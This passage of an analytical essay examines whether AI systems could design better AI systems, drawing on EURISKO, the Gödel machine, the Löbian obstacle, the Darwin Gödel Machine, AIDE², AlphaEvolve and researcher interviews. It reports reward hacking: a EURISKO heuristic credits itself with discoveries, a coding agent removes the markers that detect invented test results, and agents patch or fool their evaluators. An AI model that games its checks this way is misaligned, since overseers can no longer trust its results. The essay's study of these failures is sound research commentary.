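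All of this depends on treating the four functions as equally likely. If nine out of ten functions we meet are f₁ or f₄, the person who guesses that the values match is right 90 per cent of the time. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the points of any function in the set always produces a function in the set. In our example, swapping *a* and *b* turns f₃ into f₂. If f₂ never occurs, the condition fails and it's better to start at *a*. They report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

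Legg and Hutter gave this reply when critics used the theorem against them, because their formula doesn't weight all environments equally. But the reply is incomplete, as David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, pointed out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Wolpert never claimed that real problems come from a uniform distribution. He argued that a method works only as well as it fits the problems it is used on, so showing that the distribution is uneven doesn't tell us which method to use. Even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on data held back from training, relies on an assumption about the world, without which choosing the worst performer would work equally well.

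So defenders of general ability have to show that real problems share a structure and that some method fits it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Real datasets compress easily, whereas data chosen uniformly at random almost never have patterns. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, as if they were images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned patterns that provably held for new cases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did networks of the same type before any training.

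As Wolpert would say, this assumes a particular distribution of problems, but here evidence supports the assumption. It also seems to hold for AI design. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a few general types of neural network replaced the separate methods that specialists had built for images, text and other data. If AI design had no structure, a design that worked for text would have been no more likely than any other to work for images. And if Wolpert's theorem ruled out a machine that could design AI, it would rule out human designers for the same reason.

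### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, used the theorem as part of a broader argument. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation, such as being an octopus or being human. He suggested that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He added that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that people with extremely high IQs don't solve problems in proportion to their scores. Chollet concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by improving only the brain, because the body, the surroundings and the culture would have to develop along with it. He expected civilisation as a whole to create AI, and thought that no individual human could do so and that no individual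 AI would design an AI greater than itself.

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted that no method suits every possible world, but argued that some methods suit far more of the likely worlds than others. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After four heads in a row, for example, it gives tails a probability of one in six. Within a few hundred tosses, the rule does almost as well on the 0.73 coin as the first predictor, and it can adapt to any other coin. A person is more general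 still, and will notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time.

Generality comes in degrees, and people have more of it than octopuses. This seems to me the right answer to the claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. As Yudkowsky remarked, we can walk on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth for what we learned here to remain useful.

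Yudkowsky was less convincing about how much experience a machine would need. He wrote that Chollet's argument shows that a mind needs some experience of its situation, but that "some" may mean three days instead of thirty years. His evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, which surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after playing against itself for three days. But Go has exact rules, a program can play millions of games quickly, and every game ends with a clear winner. AI research has no comparable simulator, and a new training method may need weeks on expensive hardware before anyone can tell whether it helped. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and the broader problems that people solve. He may be right, but the broader problems could still take much longer to master if each trial needs more time and computing power.

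Chollet's evidence about exceptional people is weak as well. Human brains differ very little in size and speed, so comparing them can't show what a much larger or faster brain could do. Yudkowsky pointed out that the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets didn't show that humans couldn't. His case against Chollet's claim about civilisation is more mixed. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so one mind can sometimes outdo a crowd. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's games. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only about fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. That would be an enormous acceleration, but in making this guess Yudkowsky concedes part of Chollet's point that a brain is only one component of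 the process.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument started again late in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said in a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are unable to do. For example, he said, even the best humans are poor at chess compared with computers because they can't remember and compare enough possible moves.

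Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that the human brain and today's large AI models can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said it was astonishing that people could invent chess at all, or the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

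LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Even if the brain is general in Hassabis's theoretical sense, they argue, people have so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also reject the popular definitions of AGI as inconsistent, unachievable or impossible to test. They propose that researchers aim instead for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't.

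Neither position seriously weakens the design premise. Hassabis's theoretical point is too weak to support it, because a home computer from 1980 could also compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory, but it couldn't have designed anything until somebody wrote the program. His remark about the 747 is more useful, because evolution didn't select people for aeronautics or AI research, yet they learned to do both. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* likewise observes that human intelligence extends to studying itself and designing new kinds of intelligence. Human intelligence is therefore one example of an ability that carries over to this kind of design, although the work took many people and several decades.

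Goldfeder and colleagues would presumably count AI research among the important things people do, so the machine they hope for could learn it. They object to building one machine that does everything. If a system divides finite energy among ever more tasks, they argue, the share for each task shrinks towards zero. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but Goldblum's experiments suggest that they often have a great deal in common, so that some of what a system learns for one task also helps with the next. If specialised systems do turn out to be better, however, a machine that excels at designing AI may come well before one that excels at everything, and Good's definition would then be stricter than is necessary for his argument.

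Both men have kept to their views. Hassabis closed his keynote at Google's I/O conference in 2026 by saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", The Decoder reported. In January, however, he had said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun still doubts that language models can learn as children do.

### Does skill at code and mathematics carry over?

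Current AI systems provide a rough test of whether problem-solving ability is general, because developers have trained them intensively on programming and mathematics. If the systems draw on one general ability, that training should also make them better at unrelated work. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thinks today's models are strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning is becoming more general.

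Tom Reed is much more sceptical in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, with little sign of one underlying ability. He points to models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses and can't practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI models, which describes one engineer spending about a week on an exercise that corrects a single weakness. If skills transferred easily, developers wouldn't need to work through them one at a time.

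Reed suggests that programming might be a special case because the text of a program is the product itself, and the internet holds an enormous amount of it. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. He compares learning such work from the internet to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that more efficient learning wouldn't help where the data don't exist, and that simulations would fail where success depends on what customers or voters will want.

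Reed offers an argument rather than a measurement, and admits that parts of it are guesses. The examples are from May 2026, and particular failures, such as the one at noughts and crosses, may not last. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring too much from either failures or successes. A system can fail at something obvious and still have outstanding general intelligence, and excellent results on one kind of task don't justify assuming broad abilities. A better test would take two copies of a model, give only one of them extra practice at code and mathematics, and compare them on work that involves neither. The spread of a single type of neural network to many fields isn't such a test, because a network that can learn many skills may still need separate practice for each.

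Good's design premise needs general ability to carry over to machine design. Reed asks about transfer in the other direction, from skill at AI research to everything else, and he is willing to suppose that machines will take over AI research completely. If he is right, a machine could master AI design through practice, and its successors could keep improving at it, without any of them becoming much better at curing diseases or running companies. Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle.

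But the lack of transfer might also hinder the design work. One objection to Reed is that automated researchers could invent a system that learns any new job quickly once it leaves the laboratory. Reed replies that they would have no way to tell which of two such systems was better without a wide range of real problems to test them on. He notes that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. If this happens even with code, which is comparatively easy to check, a machine that designs general learners could spend a long time improving its test scores without making better learners.

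## Using the ability to build another designer

We can judge a chess program by watching it play, but to judge a program that designs chess programs, we have to let it design some and then watch those play. This extra step makes a designer harder to evaluate than most other products, and a designer of designers is harder still. According to an older objection, any attempt to have a machine build a better designer must fail, because no machine can produce anything better than itself.

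### Ashby and selection

Ashby took up this objection in a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* If a machine contains only what its designer put in, it seems unable to do more than the designer could. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that reprints several of Ashby's papers, summarises his answer. A machine that can use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer gave it, because the environment has become a second designer.

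In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby argued that producing ideas is easy and that the hard part is rejecting the bad ones. He calculated that if we read the collisions of air molecules as a binary code, every cubic centimetre of air produces the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. But it also produces a vast number of false equations, which a mathematician would reject.

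Selection can happen in two stages, and the second can be much larger than the first. Ashby imagined a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green. Choosing between two possibilities is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer can choose a test and leave a machine to find something that passes it. Ashby built such a machine, the Homeostat, in which four connected boxes each moved a needle. Whenever the needles left their central positions, the device tried new settings from a table of random numbers until the needles settled. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations without knowing which would work.

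He saw that such a search might take too long. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred options each, checking every combination at one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. If the searcher can settle each component separately, there are only 100,000 options to check, which takes a little over a day at the same rate. He expected real problems to be closer to the second case, at least in part.

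This answers the objection, since people can often recognise a solution they could not have found. But in Ashby's examples the designer can state the test in advance, such as whether the needles are centred or whether fewer than 100,000 people are unemployed. A machine that searches for better designers needs a test of design ability, and Ashby's argument doesn't supply one.

### Von Neumann's threshold

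Von Neumann considered a related worry in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry out the description. We would therefore expect each machine to be simpler than its parent. Yet living things reproduce, and over many generations they have become more complicated. Von Neumann showed how a machine could do the same:

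1. Part A builds any machine whose description it receives.
2. Part B copies descriptions.
3. Part C makes A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.
4. Someone gives the combination of A, B and C a description of itself. It builds another combination of A, B and C, complete with the description.

If the description also covers an extra device, the offspring has a working part that its parent lacked. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build equally or more complicated ones. He did not know where the threshold lies.

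Von Neumann's automaton follows a description without needing to understand it. It does not design anything, so the plan for the extra device has to come from somewhere else. He noted that a random change to the description would act like a mutation, which the offspring would inherit if they could still reproduce. Software is trivial to copy, so an AI system crosses this threshold easily. The hard part is improving the description more often than random changes would.

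### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to get a program to do this. His earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with 243 heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try and which results look interesting. AM could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it discovered. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it seemed straightforward to add the study of heuristics as one more field for the program to explore. Lenat (1983) reported in *EURISKO* that this was much harder than he had expected. He had conceived the new program, EURISKO, in 1976, and it had only just begun to succeed.

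EURISKO worked in a cycle:

1. It selected a topic, such as games or number theory.
2. It selected the most promising task on that topic's list, after checking whether the reasons for the task still held.
3. It ran the heuristics relevant to the task, which could create new concepts or modify old ones.
4. It recorded the time spent and the results, adjusted its ratings of what it had used, and usually put a failed task back on the list.

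EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so one heuristic could operate on another. In one run, a heuristic recommended generalizing a rule that had often succeeded, and another generalized it by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new rule's conditions were met much more often, but the rule didn't help any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

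EURISKO's best-known results came from a science fiction war game, Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. Lenat gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships and 146 concepts from the rules. It altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. This fleet won the American tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

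The second win is better evidence of growing design ability, because one of the program's own heuristics contributed to it. EURISKO had concluded in 1981 that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. When the rules changed, it used this heuristic to design a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the final. But the skill was narrow, and Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101.

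Outside the game, the results varied. In three-dimensional chip design, EURISKO found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, and Lenat's team made it the building block of their chips. In mathematics, it found 200 concepts of interest in about 500 hours, and 11 of them were valuable new heuristics. None of the new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory was powerful.

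EURISKO did worst at changing itself. Lenat had stored its control procedure as ordinary concepts so that the program could improve it, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". He observed that a large program has thousands of interdependent parts, so most random changes break something. Changes to heuristics began to work only after he replaced long blocks of code with short pieces that each had a labelled purpose, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO eventually proposed some of the labels, but Lenat and his colleagues had begun the redesign, so people had done much of the work that made self-modification possible.

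Lenat also intervened during the runs, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked after about every 12 hours of machine time. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first tournament win and EURISKO 40, and thought that neither could have won alone. That split is his impression, and a run without his intervention would have been a better measure. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of his earlier program, AM, did not match what it did, which made it hard to tell where its discoveries came from. According to LessWrong, the need to enter many concepts by hand for every new field also limited EURISKO and led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge.

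Two of Lenat's observations apply to any program that designs designers. The first is that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic was any good. If every level multiplies the work by twelve, judging a heuristic that writes heuristics takes 144 tests, and the next level up takes 1,728.

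The second concerns cheating. One new heuristic quickly reached a rating of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat's team found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could also modify any safeguard they wrote, so they finally put a small part of its code where the rest could not change it.

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO made changes first and found out afterwards whether they helped. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which dates from 2003, needs proof in advance. It works as follows:

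1. *Initial program.* The machine starts with a program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Neither has to be good at its job.
2. *Axioms.* It has formal statements that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about the environment, along with the rules of logic and arithmetic.
3. *Utility function.* A formula defines what the machine should maximise, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
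4. *Proof search.* It systematically runs short programs that derive theorems from the axioms.
5. *Target theorem.* It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
6. *Rewrite.* Once it has such a proof, it makes the change. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof search.

If the machine keeps searching, it might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore argued that the machine can't trap itself by taking a small gain that rules out a larger one, as long as the axioms are true.

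Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that the required proofs are generally impractical to obtain. One reason is that the benefit of a change to an AI system usually depends on facts that nobody has written down as axioms. To prove that a new type of network will learn better from text, the machine would need a formal description of the text and of how training behaves. The search is also extremely slow. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, a 100-bit program that produces the proof gets about one part in 10³⁰ of the time. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, from which the machine takes its name, also implies that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, so the machine could search forever without making a rewrite that would improve it.

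### The Löbian obstacle

Even a machine with plenty of time and good axioms would have trouble approving a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered a machine that acts only when it has proved, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. The machine is trying to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

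If the parent could list everything its successor would do, it could check each action. But a successor worth building will find proofs that the parent hasn't found, so the parent needs a general guarantee. For every action *b*, it must prove in T that

if T proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T also proves φ. When φ is "*b* is safe", this means that if the parent can prove the guarantee for an action *b*, it can also prove that *b* is safe. If it can prove the guarantee for every action, it can prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A theory with correct axioms can't prove something false, so it can't supply the guarantee for every action.

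The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, if we add to T an axiom that everything T proves is true, a machine that uses the enlarged theory can approve one that uses T. But that successor can approve only a machine that uses a still weaker theory. If the first machine starts with ten such axioms, each generation has one fewer than the last, and none are left after ten generations.

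This obstacle is specific to designing designers, since a bridge's engineer has no reasoning to certify. But it applies only to a machine that insists on certainty. Human researchers can't prove that their own reasoning is sound, and they still train students who surpass them. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and eventually comes to trust its own future judgements. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that a designer can avoid the obstacle by accepting good evidence instead of demanding proof.

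### Testing instead of proof

Recent systems rely on evidence from tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, starts with a coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files through surrounding code called a harness. The harness determines which tools the model has and what input it receives. The system picks an agent from an archive, gives it a record of its failures and has it rewrite its own harness. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it still works. The language model, the problems and the rules for choosing agents stay fixed.

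The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains carried over to other language models. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and its agents ended up with lower scores. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. As Srikanth and colleagues point out, the result depends on the assumption that skill at software engineering can stand in for skill at improving one's own design. That seems reasonable for a harness, which is ordinary software, but less so for a new way of training models. One agent also repeated the trick that Lenat had seen. Asked to stop the model from inventing test results, it removed the markers that the researchers used to detect the invented results.

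Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI tested agents on AI research itself. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-type puzzle, with a fixed budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. AIDE² accepts a rewrite only if the research agent's solutions score better on data that this agent never sees. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had looked better on the scores the agent could see, so the hidden data affected which rewrites were accepted.

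In an eight-day run without human intervention, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best solution. It also gives the language model short summaries rather than the full history, making prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

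Weco then compared the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run. Three involved familiar kinds of work: contest problems in optimisation, machine-learning competitions and research code. The fourth, improving the core of a physics-based weather model, was new to the system.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent at step 47 | Agent at step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
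| MLE-Bench (average percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (average improvement, %) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent clearly transferred. The comparison with the human-built agent is more mixed. The difference on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error, and the lead on MLE-Bench is small. The weather result is striking but comes from a single task with three runs. The starting agent was already about as good as the human-built one on the contest problems, so beating two years of human work was less of an achievement than it sounds.

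The agents also cheated less. In a separate test on code for graphics processors, Weco measured how often a program looked faster in isolation but lost most of that gain or crashed in a real training run. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, although nobody had selected agents for this.

In the main run, the human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites and the improved agents wrote none, although Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement. The human-built agent used Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger language model than the Gemini 3 Flash inside the agents it edited. The run therefore shows that an AI system can design a better research agent, but it leaves open whether a better research agent designs better research agents, as Chalmers's induction requires.

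The researchers tested that claim separately in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The AI-designed agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive with so few runs. Chance affects both the agents' work and the choice between agents, but the researchers could not afford more runs. The test already required up to 300 new research agents, each of which had to work through the whole set of tasks. Lenat had the same problem with cost, though his tests were much less expensive.

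### Who sets the test

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves and distinguishes two kinds of process. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed reference point outside the system. The survey found that nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement.

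The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both belong there, since people chose the tests and the rules for using them. EURISKO came closer to the open-ended kind until Lenat had to protect part of its code. Researchers have shown that machines can redesign the software around a fixed model and that some of the gains carry over to new tasks, but none of these three systems produced a new language model.

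An intelligence explosion might not require the open-ended kind of design ability. If people could write one test that measured design ability accurately at every level, machines could keep improving against it without changing it. But a fixed test stops being useful once the best designers all get full marks, and somebody then has to write a harder one. If people have to do this for every generation, the process can go no faster than they can learn to judge designers more capable than they are.

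Even a fixed test can be hard to keep separate from the system it evaluates. In one of AIDE²'s tasks, the hidden scoring program failed on every case whenever a single case crashed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this, so it had altered its own evaluation, much as Lenat's heuristic had done. The patch made the scoring more accurate, but people had to examine both changes to determine that this one was a repair and the heuristic's was a fraud.

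## The steps of AI design and which have become automatic search

Writing the test is one of several jobs in making an AI system. Someone also has to choose a goal, propose a change, write the code, run small experiments, read the results, decide which ideas should get more computing power, and train and evaluate the full-sized system. The design premise covers all of these jobs. Over the past decade, researchers have used automatic search for several of them, in which a program tries many candidates and keeps the best. But people have usually decided which candidates the program could try and what counted as best.

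### One change from start to finish

Google's Gemini language models train slightly faster because of a change that Gemini models helped to design. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how this happened. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve code. The code in question multiplies matrices, large tables of numbers that make up much of the work of training a network. A chip does this faster if the program divides the multiplication into blocks, or tiles, of the right size. The right size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the software, so good rules for choosing it are hard to write by hand. The change went through these steps:

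1. *Goal.* Engineers wanted a rule that would choose good tile sizes for matrices of any shape.
2. *Proposal.* Language models suggested changes to the rule.
3. *Code.* The models wrote each suggestion as code. The rule affects only how the chip divides the work, so a bad suggestion could waste time but could not make the answers wrong.
4. *Small experiments.* AlphaEvolve timed each version on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes that the researchers had collected from real use.
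5. *Reading the results.* The faster version was the better one. The other half of the shapes showed whether the gain was general.
6. *Scaling up.* Google put the winning rule into production. On average it made the multiplication 23 per cent faster than the rule that experts had designed.
7. *Training and evaluation.* The time needed to train Gemini fell by 1 per cent.

The last two figures imply that this multiplication took only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The saving in labour was larger. Novikov and colleagues report that a few days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the human effort at weeks.

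Most changes are harder to judge than a new tile rule, which doesn't alter the model's answers, so the designers only have to measure its speed. A new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections during training, changes what the network learns. Its designers have to train small models with it, compare them with models trained the old way, and then guess whether the gain will hold in a model thousands of times larger.

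### What researchers say they do

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) held hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. Four had helped to develop large language models in leading companies or open-source projects. The interviewees described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. When a bug or strange result needed its own investigation, they went through a smaller loop within the main one. Owen used their answers to sort the parts of the work by how easily AI could take them over.

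| Part of the work | Examples | Automation, as seen in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction, thinking of improvements | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Turning ideas into experiments, setting priorities | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making code faster or reducing its use of memory | Unclear |
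| Debugging | Reproducing errors and fixing them | Easier |
| Organising large training runs | Allocating computers, tracing hardware faults | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, resolving errors | Easier |
| Analysing results | Deciding whether the results support the hypothesis, and why | Harder |

The tile rule is performance engineering, so within a year AlphaEvolve had done something this group had been unsure about.

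The parts that looked hardest to automate also take the least time. Six participants stressed that planning is important, but their descriptions suggest that it is quick. All eight said that engineering and debugging could take a lot of time. They disagreed about how much automating the engineering would help. One thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would do the work that fills 60 per cent of their working time. Another expected it to save hours or days in a project of several months, and argued that researchers who write the code themselves notice decisions that may later explain a failure.

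A third participant raised a problem for any automated experiment. If an agent tests a new network design and reports that it failed, the design may be bad or the agent may have made a coding mistake. A search that can't distinguish the two will discard good ideas. Another participant pointed out that some new training methods work only at a very large scale, so their value would be missed in small experiments.

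Owen asked eight participants about the next five years. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on research. By March 2026 an agent was running experiments on a small language model for days at a time, so the first two look closest to the truth on this point. All eight had expected automation to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

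A larger study followed a year later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were in academia. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming and then works with increasing autonomy until it can make scientific discoveries. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Like Ashby in 1956, two of them thought the real difficulty was validation, since a model can easily produce many ideas but somebody has to reject the bad ones.

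A professor in the study saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and imagined AI searching through an enormous space of settings and decisions that affect a model, with enough computing power to keep improving it. A PhD student doubted that current language models could have the ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. I think both could be right, because the professor was describing a search among known options with a known measure of success, and researchers have neither for the work the student had in mind.

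### Whether an explosion would follow

As the interviewers defined it, an intelligence explosion eventually continues without people. All but two participants were willing to discuss an explosion as if it would follow naturally from automating AI research, though they disagreed about its timing and speed. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews. They mentioned computing power as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. One company researcher expected gradual change and objected to treating self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try" and get working.

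Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. More sceptical participants replied that companies have investors to impress. One academic said colleagues might mock anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion, and another thought academic culture rewards criticism for its own sake. These pressures are reasons to distrust both groups a little, but they don't settle whether the obstacles exist.

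The counts come from 25 people and can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chosen through publications, workshops and personal contacts, and about one in seven accepted. One author identified the themes alone, and the AI model Claude sorted some of the participants' positions into categories. The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts, and often concern how to tell a good idea from a bad one.

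### Search spaces and evaluators

A researcher needs three things to turn a design step into a search. The search space is the set of candidate designs the program may try. The proposer is the method for choosing which candidate to try next. The evaluator is the test or measure for judging whether one candidate is better than another.

Suppose a network has six layers, and each can be one of four types and have one of three widths. That gives 12⁶ possible networks, or about three million. Training each for five minutes on one machine would take 28 years, so the proposer has to be selective. It might pick networks at random, make small changes to the best one so far, or learn from the results which features tend to help. The evaluator trains each chosen network and measures its errors on data held back from training. No proposer can find the best design if it needs a fifth type of layer, and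 a better proposer will only reach the wrong design sooner if the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, researchers at Google, used one neural network to design others, a method known as neural architecture search. A controller network generated a description of a new network, which the system then trained to recognise small photographs. The new network's accuracy was the reward that trained the controller to generate better descriptions. The search trained 12,800 networks, using up to 800 graphics processors at once, and the best network rivalled the best human designs.

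Much of the design skill in these searches came from the people who had chosen the options. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared later methods of this kind with random search in the same search space. A version of random search in which the candidates shared their trained connections did slightly better than a leading method on a language task and came close to it on photographs. This was possible because experts had filled the space with components that already worked well, so most combinations were good. The program was still useful because it tried more combinations than a person would have the patience to try.

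In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to remove more of this help with AutoML-Zero. They gave the search basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying vectors, instead of ready-made layers. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The search copied a successful candidate, changed the copy at random, tested it and discarded the oldest candidate. Starting from empty programs, it found small neural networks and the standard method of training them, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error.

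In this larger space, random search did much worse than evolution because very few of the possible programs learn anything. That makes AutoML-Zero better evidence that a machine can discover a learning method. But the methods it found had been known for decades, and it found them on easy tasks such as telling two kinds of small picture apart. People had also chosen the operations, the three-part structure, the tasks and the score. Random changes rarely help when so much can vary, as Lenat had found with EURISKO, so a search over all the code in a modern AI system would need a better way to choose which changes to try.

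### AlphaEvolve

Language models make better guesses because they have read a great deal of code and research. AlphaEvolve combines them with evolution:

1. The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The user can add instructions, equations or research papers.
2. The system selects an earlier program from its database, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
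3. Gemini models suggest edits. In the 2025 version, a fast model produced many suggestions and a stronger model added fewer but better ones.
4. The system runs the edited program and scores it. It can start with easy tests, so that it doesn't waste hours of computing on a bad candidate.
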